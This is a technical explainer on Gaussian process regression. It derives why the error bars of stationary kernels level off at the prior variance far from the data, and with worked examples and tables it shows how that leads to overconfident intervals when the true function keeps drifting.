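# Why stationary Gaussian process kernels become overconfident far from their data, and kernels whose uncertainty grows instead

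## Gaussian process regression and its error bars

Gaussian process regression is a statistical method for estimating an unknown function from a limited number of measurements. For any input, it gives a predicted value and an error bar. Geostatisticians call it kriging, and engineers use it as a fast substitute for slow computer simulations. It is also a common model in Bayesian optimisation, a procedure for choosing experiments one after another. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) recommends this procedure to chemists and materials scientists. Bayesian optimisation favours experiments with a good predicted result or a wide error bar, so a wrong error bar can lead a laboratory to choose poor experiments.

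With the most commonly used settings, the error bars widen for a short distance past the last measurement and then keep a fixed width, however far out the prediction goes. That width is sometimes right, but it is too narrow if the function keeps drifting.

### The prior and its kernel

Gaussian process regression starts from a prior, a probability distribution over functions that represents what the user assumes before seeing any data. In the chapter *Regression* of their textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, Rasmussen and Williams (2006) define a Gaussian process (GP) as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which are jointly Gaussian. In regression, these variables are the values f(x) of the unknown function, one for each input x.

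A mean function and a kernel completely specify a GP. The mean m(x) is the expected value of f(x), and most users set it to zero after subtracting the average of the data. The kernel k(x, x') is the covariance between f(x) and f(x'). The prior variance at x is k(x, x), and its square root measures how far f(x) may plausibly lie from the mean before anyone has measured anything. When k(x, x') is large for two different inputs, learning one value reveals a good deal about the other. Duvenaud's *The Kernel Cookbook* attributes almost all of a GP's behaviour on new inputs to the choice of kernel.

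A kernel must be a symmetric, positive definite function of two inputs. Positive definite means that the double sum Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) is never negative, for any inputs x₁, …, xₙ and any weights a₁, …, aₙ. Kernels must meet this condition because the double sum is the variance of the weighted sum Σᵢ aᵢ f(xᵢ), and a variance cannot be negative.

### Stationary kernels and the Matérn family

A kernel is stationary if it depends only on the difference x − x'. Shifting both inputs by the same amount then changes nothing, and the prior variance k(x, x) is the same everywhere. That constant is the signal variance, σ_f². If the kernel depends only on the distance r between the inputs, Rasmussen and Williams call it isotropic as well. (Later sections come to kernels that are not stationary.)

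The length scale ℓ sets the distance over which the correlation falls off. Most stationary kernels in practical use belong to the Matérn family, which adds a smoothness parameter ν. The general formula contains a Bessel function, but for ν = 1/2, 3/2, 5/2 and so on it reduces to a polynomial times an exponential. Karvonen and Oates (2026), in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*, give the closed forms for ν = 1/2 and 3/2. As ν goes to infinity, the Matérn kernel converges to the Gaussian kernel, also called the squared exponential or RBF kernel.

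| Kernel | k divided by σ_f² | Functions drawn from the GP | Correlation at r = ℓ | Correlation at r = 3ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matérn, ν = 1/2 | exp(−r/ℓ) | continuous, not differentiable | 0.37 | 0.050 |
| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | (1 + √3 r/ℓ) exp(−√3 r/ℓ) | differentiable once | 0.48 | 0.034 |
| Gaussian (ν → ∞) | exp(−r²/2ℓ²) | differentiable infinitely often | 0.61 | 0.011 |

Of the three kernels, the Gaussian has the highest correlation at one length scale and the lowest at three. All three have little correlation beyond a few length scales.

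Authors define ℓ differently, which matters when comparing fitted values. *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2018) uses exp(−r²/γ²) for the Gaussian kernel, so its γ is √2 times the ℓ in the table.

### Conditioning on data

Suppose there are n measurements, yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ, where the errors εᵢ are independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance σ². Under the prior, the n measurements and the unknown value f(x) at a new input are jointly Gaussian. The standard rule for conditioning one part of a Gaussian vector on another then gives the distribution of f(x) after seeing the data, the posterior. It is again Gaussian, with mean and variance

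μ(x) = k_n(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

V(x) = k(x,x) − k_n(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k_n(x)

Here y is the column of measured values. K is the n × n matrix of prior covariances between the function's values at the training inputs, with k(xᵢ, xⱼ) in row i and column j. I is the identity matrix, so adding σ²I to K adds the noise variance to each diagonal entry. The column k_n(x) holds the covariances between f(x) and the function's value at each training input. The superscript ᵀ denotes the transpose, which turns a column into a row, and ⁻¹ denotes the matrix inverse. These formulas assume a prior mean of zero; otherwise one subtracts the prior mean from y and adds m(x) to the predicted mean.

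The posterior mean μ(x) is a weighted sum of the measurements. The predictive variance V(x) is the prior variance at x minus a nonnegative term, which is the amount by which the measurements reduce uncertainty about f(x).

V(x) comes from multiplying out the variance of the error f(x) − μ(x). Let w = (K + σ²I)⁻¹k_n(x), so that μ(x) = wᵀy. The covariance between the error and the measurements y is k_n(x)ᵀ − wᵀ(K + σ²I), which is zero. Since the error and the measurements are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance makes them independent, so the error has the same distribution whatever values the measurements took.

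An example with one measurement keeps the arithmetic visible. Suppose someone studies the air temperature along a road, as a deviation from a known average, with a Matérn-1/2 kernel, σ_f = 3 degrees and ℓ = 10 km. The thermometer has a noise standard deviation of 1 degree, and its only reading, at kilometre 0, is 4 degrees above average. With n = 1 the matrix K + σ²I is the single number 9 + 1 = 10. At kilometre 5 the covariance with the measured spot is 9 exp(−0.5) ≈ 5.46, so

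μ = 5.46 × 4 / 10 ≈ 2.2 and V = 9 − 5.46² / 10 ≈ 6.0.

A Gaussian variable lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time, so the 95% interval for the temperature at kilometre 5 is 2.2 ± 1.96 × √6.0, or −2.6 to 7.0 degrees. At kilometre 0 the same formulas give 3.6 ± 1.9 degrees.

### What the variance depends on

The measured values y appear in μ(x) but not in V(x). If the thermometer had read 12 degrees at kilometre 0 instead of 4, the prediction at kilometre 5 would have moved to 6.6, but the variance would still have been 6.0. A reading of 12 is almost four standard deviations from the prior mean and ought to make the user doubt that σ_f is 3, yet it would not widen the interval.

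So as long as the hyperparameters (σ_f, ℓ and σ) stay fixed, the locations of the data determine the error bar, and a user can compute it before taking any measurements. Karvonen and Oates prove that adding a measurement never increases the error bar at any input. The reduction is largest close to the new measurement. Gramacy (2020), in the chapter *Gaussian Process Regression* of his textbook *Surrogates*, describes the shape as a string of sausages, narrow at the data points and wide between them.

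V(x) can also be interpreted without random functions. Every kernel has an associated space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, with a norm that grows with a function's size and roughness. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, show that for noise-free data √V(x) equals the worst error the posterior mean can make at x over all functions with norm at most one. If the true function has norm 5, the posterior mean can be off by up to 5√V(x). The worst-case error therefore varies across inputs in proportion to √V(x), but its size also depends on the function's norm, which the user does not know.

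### Fitting the hyperparameters

In practice nobody knows σ_f, ℓ and σ in advance. The usual method chooses the values that maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the probability density of the measured values after averaging over all functions in the prior. Since y is Gaussian with covariance K + σ²I, its logarithm has a closed form:

log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log |K + σ²I| − (n/2) log 2π

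Rasmussen (2022), in *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, interprets the first term as the fit to the data and the second, which contains the determinant of K + σ²I, as a penalty on complexity. A kernel that makes almost any set of measurements plausible does well on the first term and badly on the second.

Fitting σ_f by maximizing the marginal likelihood makes the error bars depend on the measured values. With the single thermometer reading, the maximum lies where σ_f² + σ² = y². If σ stays at 1, a reading of 12 degrees raises σ_f from 3 to almost 12, which widens every error bar along the road. One reading is too little data to fit a variance, but the measured values affect the error bars in the same way with more data.

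Rasmussen and Williams show how much the curve and its error bars depend on the fitted hyperparameters. They drew data from a GP with a Gaussian kernel, ℓ = 1, σ_f = 1 and σ = 0.1, then fixed the length scale at a wrong value and refitted the other two. With ℓ = 0.3, the fitted noise fell to 0.00005, the curve bent sharply to pass through every point, and the error bars grew quickly away from each point. With ℓ = 3, the fitted noise rose to 0.89, and the curve varied slowly, with most of the scatter explained as noise. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher for the true values than for either of these fits.

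Two limits of this procedure matter for extrapolation. First, it produces a single best setting of the hyperparameters, which the formula for V(x) then treats as known. Williams, in *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*, contrasts this maximisation with integrating over the hyperparameters and mentions Markov chain Monte Carlo, a sampling method, as an alternative. Second, K contains only covariances between pairs of training inputs, so the kernel's values at distances greater than any between two measurements never enter the score.

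### Uncertainty about the function, and noise

V(x) measures uncertainty about f(x), the actual temperature at a point on the road. A new thermometer reading there also contains its own noise, so its variance is V(x) + σ². At kilometre 5 the variance is 7.0 instead of 6.0, and the 95% interval for the reading runs from −3.0 to 7.4 degrees.

After a hundred readings at kilometre 0, V(0) falls from 0.9 to about 0.01, but the next reading will still scatter around the true temperature with a standard deviation of about 1 degree. Yu and colleagues call the uncertainty that more data can remove "epistemic".

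Some models use heteroscedastic noise, meaning that the noise variance changes with the input, for example because an instrument is less precise at high temperatures. In the formulas, a diagonal matrix with a separate variance for each measurement replaces σ²I. Kanagawa and colleagues point out that GP regression allows this, and even correlated noise, without further difficulty. A noise variance that rises with x widens the intervals for new readings, but it does not change the prior variance k(x,x), which V(x) can never exceed, so it does not address the overconfidence discussed here. Below, "input-dependent uncertainty" always refers to the behaviour of V(x).

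### Coverage and overconfidence

Extrapolation is prediction at inputs outside the range of the training inputs. If the road has readings between kilometres 0 and 50, predicting at kilometre 20 is interpolation in the everyday sense, and predicting at kilometre 80 is extrapolation.

Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value. Suppose the temperature study produces an interval like the one above for each of 200 roads, and someone later establishes the true temperature at kilometre 5 of each road. If 190 of the 95% intervals contain the true temperature, the coverage is 95%, which matches the stated level. If only 140 do, the coverage is 70% and the intervals are overconfident. Coverage can also be too high. An interval from −100 to 100 degrees would contain the true temperature on every road but would be useless, so a fair comparison of two methods must also compare the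 widths of their intervals.

If the function is drawn from the GP with the hyperparameters the user has assumed, the 95% interval has 95% coverage at every input, near the data or far from it, because the error f(x) − μ(x) is then Gaussian with variance V(x), by the argument above. This coverage is an average over many functions drawn from that prior. It is not guaranteed for a function of some other kind, or for a prior with the wrong σ_f.

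Real applications often have just one function, so coverage has to be estimated from many test inputs on the same curve. Errors at neighbouring inputs tend to have the same sign and similar size, so if the curve turns away from the prediction just past the last measurement, a whole run of test points can fall outside their intervals at once. A hundred test points on one curve may therefore give only as much information about coverage as a handful of independent trials.

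Karvonen and Oates call a GP model overconfident if its standard deviation √V(x) is "much" smaller than the actual error at x, a definition that can be applied to a single prediction. They set no threshold for "much". An error of fifty standard deviations clearly meets the definition, but one of two and a half is weak evidence, because even a correct model produces an error at least that large about 1% of the time. Only a count over many cases can show whether such errors occur too often.

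## Why the predictive variance levels off

In the formula V(x) = k(x,x) − k_n(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k_n(x), the subtracted term is the reduction in variance due to the measurements. For nearly all stationary kernels in use, this reduction approaches zero as x moves away from the data, so V(x) rises towards a plateau at the signal variance σ_f².

### The derivation

As x moves away from every training input, with the data and hyperparameters fixed, only the column k_n(x) changes in the predictive variance V(x) = k(x,x) − k_n(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k_n(x). The first term is σ_f² everywhere because the kernel is stationary, and the matrix (K + σ²I)⁻¹ depends only on the training inputs and the hyperparameters. Each entry k(x, xᵢ) of k_n(x) tends to zero as the distance between x and xᵢ grows, so the subtracted term also tends to zero and V(x) → σ_f².

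The posterior mean μ(x) = k_n(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y contains the same shrinking column, multiplied by a vector that does not depend on x, so it tends to zero, or to the prior mean if the user chose a nonzero one.

Far from the data, then, the prediction is the prior. In the road example from the previous section, σ_f = 3 degrees, ℓ = 10 km and the readings lie between kilometres 0 and 50. The 95% interval for the temperature at kilometre 200 extends 5.9 degrees either side of the average, and the interval at kilometre 2,000 is the same. The readings affect this interval only through the fitted value of σ_f.

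Scheidegger (2026), in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*, sets this derivation as an exercise, using the function sin(2πx)e^(−x) measured on the interval from 0 to 1. The fitted Gaussian kernel has a length scale of about 0.2. At x = 3 the correlation with the nearest measurement is exp(−50), or about 10⁻²², too small to affect a computer's arithmetic, so the predicted value is 0 and its standard deviation is the fitted σ_f, about 0.5.

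Authors sometimes present the widening of error bars away from the data as a safeguard. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) attaches a GP to each leaf of a decision tree so that predictions outside the training data become less certain. Their variance does grow, but it levels off at the prior variance, so a query five length scales from the data gets practically the same error bar as one fifty length scales away. A Bayesian optimisation procedure that looks for wide error bars therefore has no basis for choosing between the two.

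### When the covariance does not die out

The derivation requires k(x, xᵢ) to tend to zero, which stationarity alone does not guarantee. By Bochner's theorem, the starting point of Wilson and Adams (2013), *Gaussian Process Kernels for Pattern Discovery and Extrapolation*, every continuous stationary kernel is a sum or integral of cosine waves with nonnegative weights. If the weights spread smoothly over a range of frequencies, they form a spectral density. The waves then cancel one another at large distances and the kernel tends to zero (the Riemann–Lebesgue lemma). *Langevin equation and fractional dynamics* (2018) uses this lemma to separate a stationary Gaussian process into independent parts, one of which has a spectral density and so a covariance that decays.

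The main exception is a kernel that puts a finite weight on a single frequency, such as σ_f² cos(2πr/p), where r is the distance and p the period. Functions drawn from this GP are sine waves of period p. Two noise-free measurements a quarter of a period apart determine the wave's amplitude and phase, so V(x) is zero at every x, however far from the data. This exception can only narrow the error bars, because V(x) never exceeds the prior variance.

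### One noise-free measurement

With a single noise-free measurement the whole curve fits in one line. Write ρ(d) for the kernel's correlation at distance d, so that k = σ_f²ρ(d). The matrix K is the single number σ_f², and the reduction is (σ_f²ρ(d))²/σ_f². Hence

V(d) = σ_f² (1 − ρ(d)²).

For the Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2, this gives V(d)/σ_f² = 1 − exp(−2d/ℓ). The table also includes three other kernels, among them the inverse quadratic kernel, whose correlation (1 + d²/ℓ²)⁻¹ decays only as a power of the distance.

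| Kernel | V/σ_f² at d = 0.5ℓ | at ℓ | at 2ℓ | at 3ℓ | Distance where V reaches 99% of σ_f² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matérn, ν = 1/2 | 0.632 | 0.865 | 0.982 | 0.9975 | 2.30ℓ |
| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | 0.384 | 0.766 | 0.980 | 0.9988 | 2.25ℓ |
| Gaussian | 0.221 | 0.632 | 0.982 | 0.9999 | 2.15ℓ |
| Inverse quadratic | 0.360 | 0.750 | 0.960 | 0.9900 | 3.00ℓ |

Within one length scale of the measurement, the predictive variance V differs considerably between kernels. By three length scales, it is within 1% of the plateau for all of them. The error bar's width is proportional to the square root of V, so it is even closer to its final value. For the inverse quadratic kernel, it reaches 99.5% of that value at 3ℓ.

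The predictive variance levels off quickly because a measurement reduces it in proportion to the square of the correlation. At distance d, the predicted deviation from the mean is ρ(d) times the measured deviation. Where the correlation is 0.1, the prediction keeps a tenth of the measured deviation, but the measurement removes only a hundredth of the variance.

*Trustworthy Prediction with Gaussian Process Knowledge Scores* (Butler, Feng and colleagues, 2025) defines a knowledge score as the reduction in variance divided by the prior variance. The score lies between 0 and 1, and with one measurement it equals ρ(d)². Butler, Feng and colleagues fitted a GP to the first 1,000 readings of the average electricity use of 370 Portuguese households, using a kernel that multiplies a periodic pattern by a Gaussian decay, and forecast the following days. The score fell as the forecast moved away from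 the data and returned to the prior. A user can therefore use the score to find where the data stop contributing and the plateau begins. But multiplying all the outputs by ten leaves the score unchanged, so it cannot be used to check whether σ_f is the right height.

### Many measurements

More measurements reduce the variance further, but they move the plateau only slightly farther from the data, as a bound on the reduction shows.

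The matrix K has no negative eigenvalues, so every eigenvalue of K + σ²I is at least σ². (*The Theory and Practice of Highly Scalable Gaussian Process Regression* (2026) uses the same fact in a proof about predictions from nearest neighbours.) Multiplying by the inverse matrix therefore cannot stretch a column by more than a factor 1/σ², and

σ_f² − V(x) ≤ Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ)² / σ².

If the kernel decreases with distance and the nearest measurement lies at distance D, the right-hand side is at most n k(D)²/σ². This bound grows linearly with the number of measurements n, but for a Matérn kernel it falls exponentially with D. With ν = 1/2, doubling n adds only 0.35ℓ to the distance at which the bound guarantees a given closeness to the plateau.

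An inequality in the other direction comes from throwing data away. Since an extra measurement never raises the variance, the variance computed from the nearest measurement alone is an upper limit:

V(x) ≤ σ_f² − k(D)² / (σ_f² + σ²).

*Posterior Variance Analysis of Gaussian Processes with Application to Average Learning Curves* (Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, 2019) tightens this limit for isotropic kernels that decrease with distance. If m measurements lie within a distance R of x, the limit becomes σ_f² − k(R)²/(σ_f² + σ²/m), which is the variance that would result from averaging m measurements taken at a single point at distance R. As m grows, the noise averages out and the limit approaches the noise-free formula σ_f²(1 − ρ(R)²). *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, 2021) notes that the result extends to kernels with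 a separate length scale for each input variable if the ball of radius R is replaced by an ellipsoid.

For Matérn kernels in one dimension, we can calculate exactly how far data on one side of x can reduce V(x). With ν = 1/2, functions drawn from the GP have the Markov property, which means that once f is known at the last measured point, earlier values add no information about f beyond it. However many measurements we have, V(x) at a distance D past the last one is therefore at least σ_f²(1 − exp(−2D/ℓ)), the variance given a single noise-free measurement at that point.

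Suppose the road has a reading at every kilometre from 0 to 50. At kilometre 80, three length scales past the last reading, the nearest-measurement inequality gives V ≤ 8.980 and the Markov argument gives V ≥ 8.977, against a plateau of 9. All fifty-one readings together therefore lower the variance there barely more than the reading at kilometre 50 does alone. The general eigenvalue bound is much looser, giving only V ≥ 7.9 at kilometre 80, though by kilometre 100 it also puts V above 8.97.

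With ν = 3/2 the functions are differentiable, and closely spaced measurements determine their slope. Predictions past the end of the data then depend on the value and slope at the last point. If both are known exactly, the variance at a distance D past that point is σ_f²[1 − e^(−2u)(1 + 2u + 2u²)], where u = √3 D/ℓ. This is the smallest variance that any amount of data on one side can produce, and it equals 0.67σ_f² at one length scale, 0.97σ_f² at two and 0.998σ_f² at three. Knowing the slope reduces the variance close to the data, where it grows as the cube of the distance, but has almost no effect three length scales out.

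Karvonen and Oates prove a related lower bound in any number of dimensions. For a Matérn kernel, at a distance δ of up to one unit from the nearest measurement, V(x) is at least a positive constant times δ^(2ν), no matter how many measurements there are. The Gaussian kernel has no such bound. Its variance still approaches σ_f² far from any finite data set, but dense data can push the rise farther and farther out. This is a separate defect, covered in its own section below.

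### Kernels with heavier tails

Common advice for extrapolation is to choose a kernel whose correlation decays more slowly. Scheidegger recommends a Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2 or 3/2 instead of the Gaussian, because the posterior then "reverts to prior more slowly".

One noise-free measurement at distance d reduces the predictive variance by a fraction exp(−2d/ℓ) with the Matérn-1/2 kernel and exp(−d²/ℓ²) with the Gaussian. If the length scales are equal, the two variances are the same at d = 2ℓ, where both have reached 98% of the plateau. The Matérn-1/2 variance is closer to the plateau at shorter distances, and the Gaussian variance is closer at longer ones. In Scheidegger's example, where the query lies ten length scales from the data, the Matérn-1/2 kernel with the same ℓ would leave a correlation of 0.00005 instead of 10⁻²², but the error bar would look identical. A refitted Matérn kernel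 may well have a longer length scale, which moves the plateau further out without changing its height.

Kernels with power-law tails maintain correlation over longer distances. In *Beyond Matérn*, Ma and Bhadra (2019) develop one for satellite measurements of carbon dioxide, which come in narrow bands with wide gaps between them. In the middle of a gap, predictions from an exponentially decaying kernel depend almost entirely on the mean function. Ma and Bhadra average Matérn kernels over a distribution of length scales, which produces the confluent hypergeometric class, named after the special function in its formula. The parameter ν sets the smoothness, as in the Matérn family, and α sets how fast the tail decays. At large distances r, the correlation falls as r^(−2α) instead of exponentially. Applying the same averaging to the Gaussian kernel gives the Cauchy kernel, of which the inverse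 quadratic is a special case.

Ma and Bhadra's average of Matérn kernels keeps some weight on distant readings when predicting the mean, as they intended. The predictive variance still levels off at the same value, because every Matérn kernel in the average equals σ_f² at distance zero, and so does the average.

A very small α is the most favourable case for the advice. The rational quadratic kernel, σ_f²(1 + r²/(2αℓ²))^(−α), also has a tail of the form r^(−2α). With α = 0.1 and one noise-free measurement, V/σ_f² is 0.54 at three length scales, 0.71 at ten and 0.89 at a hundred, so the error bars keep widening over any distance a user is likely to care about. But at each of those distances they are narrower than those of the Matérn kernels in the table with the same σ_f and ℓ. A heavier tail gives distant measurements more influence, and measurements can only reduce the variance. If the intervals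 far from the data are too narrow, lengthening the tail at a fixed σ_f makes them narrower still. A longer tail can help only if σ_f also rises, and the next section discusses when a given σ_f is too low.

### Spectral mixture kernels

Some stationary kernels extrapolate well over long distances, which seems to count against the whole argument. The best-known are the spectral mixture kernels of Wilson and Adams. They model the spectral density as a sum of Gaussian bumps, and for one input variable the resulting kernel is

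k(r) = Σ_q w_q exp(−2π²r²v_q) cos(2πrμ_q).

Each component q is a cosine wave of frequency μ_q inside a Gaussian envelope. A narrower spectral bump (smaller √v_q) makes the envelope decay more slowly, so the pattern persists longer.

Wilson and Adams trained such a kernel on 200 months of carbon dioxide readings from Mauna Loa in Hawaii and predicted the next 301 months. The fitted spectrum had a sharp peak at the yearly frequency, so the predicted seasonal pattern continued for decades, and all the true readings stayed inside the 95% band. This is only one time series, but it shows that a stationary kernel can carry information far past the data.

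A made-up seasonal kernel shows how the variance rises before it levels off. The kernel has one component with a period of 12 months and an envelope exp(−r²/2L²) with L = 120 months, and the data are two noise-free readings three months apart. V is about 1% of σ_f² a year later, a little over 60% after ten years, and 98% after twenty. This curve is close to that of a Gaussian kernel with a length scale of ten years, because the envelope determines when the forecast gives way to the prior, while the cosine determines the forecast's shape.

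At r = 0 every exponential and every cosine equals one, so the signal variance is the sum of the weights w_q and, as before, V(x) can never exceed it. The kernel has a long reach because V(x) starts low near the data and climbs slowly. Even if the seasonal swing grew year after year, the band would not widen beyond the limit set by the sum of the weights.

Chen, van Laarhoven and Marchiori (2020), in *Gaussian Processes with Skewed Laplace Spectral Mixture Kernels for Long-term Forecasting*, object that the Gaussian envelopes still decay too quickly. An earlier kernel that they build on replaces the Gaussian bumps with sharply peaked Laplace distributions. Its envelope is 1/(1 + s²r²/2), where s is the width of the peak, so it has a power-law tail. Chen and colleagues skew each peak, which lengthens the range further. In all of these kernels, each component still equals its weight at r =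 0, so the sum of the weights remains the ceiling on the predictive variance. Chen and colleagues name stationarity as a limitation of their kernel.

### Student-t processes

A Student-t process changes the distribution instead of the kernel. Shah, Wilson and Ghahramani (2014), in *Student-t Processes as Alternatives to Gaussian Processes*, show that one can obtain it from a GP by treating the overall scale of the kernel as unknown, with an inverse-gamma prior, and averaging over it. The posterior mean keeps the GP's formula. The predictive variance is the GP's multiplied by

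(η + β − 2) / (η + n − 2), where β = yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y.

Here η > 2 is the number of degrees of freedom, which controls how heavy the tails are, and the kernel includes the noise. β measures how large the readings are relative to their expected size under the prior. If the prior is right, β is n on average and the factor is close to one. Tracey and Wolpert (2018), in *Upgrading from Gaussian Processes to Student's-T Processes*, stress that the adjustment can widen the band when the readings vary more than expected and narrow it when they vary less.

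In the thermometer example, the error bars now depend on the reading. With η = 5, a reading of 12 degrees gives β = 144/10 = 14.4, which multiplies the variance by 17.4/4 = 4.35. The variance at kilometre 5 rises from 6.0 to 26, and the plateau rises from 9 to 39. With the reading of 4 degrees, the factor is 1.15.

The gain mostly disappears if the user has already fitted the scale, because choosing a common scale for σ_f² and σ² by maximising the GP's marginal likelihood makes β equal to n and the factor exactly one. Whether or not the scale was fitted, the factor depends on the readings and their locations but not on the query point x. It multiplies the variance at kilometre 60 and at kilometre 2,000 by the same number, so the band levels off at the same distance as before, only at a different height.

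## When a plateau is overconfidence

A band that stops widening is too narrow only if the function strays farther from the prior mean than the band allows. The argument that stationary kernels are overconfident far from their data therefore has three premises:

1. Far from the data, the 95% interval has a fixed width, and its centre is the prior mean.
2. That width reflects how much the function varied inside the training range.
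3. Outside the training range, the true function goes on moving away from the prior mean.

If all three hold, coverage falls as the prediction reaches farther out.

Premise 1 is a theorem, proved in the previous section for every kernel whose covariance goes to zero with distance. Premise 2 describes common practice, since people usually fit σ_f to the training data. Premise 3 is a claim about the world that the mathematics of kernels cannot establish.

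If the function moves away without limit, coverage eventually falls towards zero, and the fitted σ_f affects only how soon. If its movement is bounded, coverage settles at a constant level, which is too low, right or too high depending on how the fitted σ_f compares with the function's long-range spread.

### A random walk past the last reading

A random walk is a function whose changes over separate stretches are independent, each with variance proportional to the stretch's length. Suppose the true function is a random walk with variance 0.2 per unit of distance, and its last measurement, at x = 0, was noise-free and equal to the prior mean of zero. We model it using a GP with a Matérn-1/2 kernel, σ_f = 1 and ℓ = 10. The GP's predictive variance at distance d is 1 − exp(−d/5), which is close to 0.2d when d is small, so the model matches the truth near x = 0.

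At distance d the true value is Gaussian with variance 0.2d, and the model's interval is 0 ± 1.96√V(d), so the coverage is 2Φ(1.96√(V(d)/(0.2d))) − 1, where Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function.

| Distance d | Predicted variance | True variance | Half-width of the model's 95% interval | Half-width needed for 95% | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 94% |
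| 10 | 0.86 | 2 | 1.82 | 2.77 | 80% |
| 50 | 1.00 | 10 | 1.96 | 6.20 | 46% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 20 | 1.96 | 8.77 | 34% |

At large distances d, the coverage is roughly 3.5/√d, so it halves each time the distance quadruples. A user could easily miss such a gradual decline. At d = 50, the interval is less than a third as wide as it should be, but it still contains 46% of random walks, so a check on a single curve has almost an even chance of passing.

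The example also favors the GP in one way, because the last reading equals the prior mean. After 50 units, a random walk is typically about 3 away from its starting value, so a last reading of 2 would be ordinary. The best forecast of a random walk is its last value, but the GP's forecast returns to the prior mean of zero. With a last reading of 2, coverage is 64% at d = 10 and 39% at d = 50.

Coverage falls faster if the function follows a trend. For example, the nuclear physics work *Quantifying the Quark Gluon Plasma* (2021) fits a GP with a Gaussian kernel to fifteen noisy readings of a straight line plus a cosine wave, taken at inputs between −1 and 1. Many correlation lengths outside that range, the prediction returns to zero while the function keeps following the line. For lines with random slopes, the typical error grows in proportion to d instead of √d, so the coverage eventually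 falls as 1/d.

### How the fit sets the width

To see how the training data set the width, take noise-free readings and hold the length scale fixed. The value of σ_f² that maximises the marginal likelihood then has a closed form, on which Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Gaussian Process Approximation*, build their analysis:

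σ̂_f² = yᵀR⁻¹y / n

Here R is the matrix of prior correlations, which is K divided by σ_f². For the Matérn-1/2 kernel and readings at equal spacing h, we can write the formula out:

σ̂_f² = (1/n) [ y₁² + Σᵢ (yᵢ₊₁ − ρyᵢ)² / (1 − ρ²) ], where ρ = exp(−h/ℓ).

Apart from the first reading, every term measures a change between neighbours. When the readings are close together, 1 − ρ² is about 2h/ℓ, and the formula becomes

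σ̂_f² ≈ (ℓ/2) × (average squared change between neighbours, divided by their spacing).

The readings determine the second factor, and the length scale determines the rest of the estimate. For the random walk above, the second factor is about 0.2, which gives σ̂_f² ≈ 0.1ℓ. Setting ℓ = 10 gives a plateau of 1, and setting ℓ = 100 gives a plateau of 10.

| ℓ | Fitted σ_f² | Predicted variance at d = 1 | Predicted variance at d = 100 | Coverage at d = 100 |
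|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.181 | 1.0 | 34% |
| 40 | 4 | 0.195 | 4.0 | 62% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.198 | 8.6 | 80% |
| True random walk | – | 0.200 | 20 | – |

The three models nearly agree one unit from the data and differ by a factor of more than eight at a hundred. (The table invites the reply that a very long length scale avoids the problem, which the section on random-walk and spline kernels takes up.)

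### What dense data cannot settle

Zhang (2004), in *Inconsistent Estimation and Asymptotically Equal Interpolations in Model-Based Geostatistics*, proved that readings from a fixed region cannot determine ℓ or the plateau, however many there are. The theorem covers Matérn kernels with a known smoothness ν, in one, two or three dimensions. Two such models with the same σ_f²/ℓ^(2ν) are equivalent on any bounded region, which means that any event with probability one under the first also has probability one under the second.

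No method can converge to the correct σ_f² for every Matérn model, even with infinitely many exact readings from the region. Suppose one did, and take two equivalent models with different signal variances. Under the first model, the estimate would converge to the first variance with probability one. Equivalent models agree on which events have probability one, so the estimate would also converge to the first variance under the second model. This contradicts the assumption that it converges to the correct variance under both.

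However, Zhang proved that if the user fixes ℓ at any value, even a wrong one, and fits σ_f² by maximum likelihood, the estimated ratio σ_f²/ℓ^(2ν) converges to the true ratio. For ν = 1/2, this ratio is σ_f²/ℓ, which stayed at 0.1 in the table.

Zhang also simulated the effect with finite samples, using 1,000 random fields on a unit square from a Matérn-1/2 kernel with σ_f² = 1 and ℓ = 0.3. Increasing the number of readings from 125 to 289 hardly changed the standard deviation of the σ_f² estimates, which went from 0.40 to 0.39, but reduced that of the ratio estimates from 0.49 to 0.29. With 289 readings, the middle 90% of the σ_f² estimates ran from 0.54 to 1.84. An estimate of 0.54 gives the interval far from the data about 85% coverage, even though the kernel family is correct and the function does not drift.

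Cross-validation, which hides some readings and predicts them from the rest, does little to show whether the plateau is at the right height. In one of Zhang's comparisons the truth had σ_f² = 1 and ℓ = 0.2. A model with σ_f² = 2 and ℓ = 0.4 gave almost the same predictions and variances at 31 new points among the readings, because it has the same ratio σ_f²/ℓ. A model with σ_f² = 1.8 and ℓ = 0.4 has a covariance curve closer to the truth but gave clearly different variances. A test on points inside the region would therefore accept a plateau at twice the true height and reject one at 1.8 times the true height.

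According to *On identifiability and consistency of the nugget in Gaussian spatial process models* (2019), noisy data in up to three dimensions determine the noise variance and the ratio, but still not σ_f² or ℓ. Averaging over the hyperparameters instead of choosing one best setting does not solve this problem. *Bayesian Fixed-domain Asymptotics for Covariance Parameters in a Gaussian Process Model* (2020) points out that if no estimator converges to the true σ_f² and ℓ, one cannot expect a posterior distribution to do so. The width of the band far from the data then still depends on the user's prior on ℓ. However, *Asymptotic analysis of maximum likelihood estimation of covariance parameters for Gaussian processes* (2020) reports that in five or more dimensions, dense data can in principle distinguish models with different σ_f² and ℓ.

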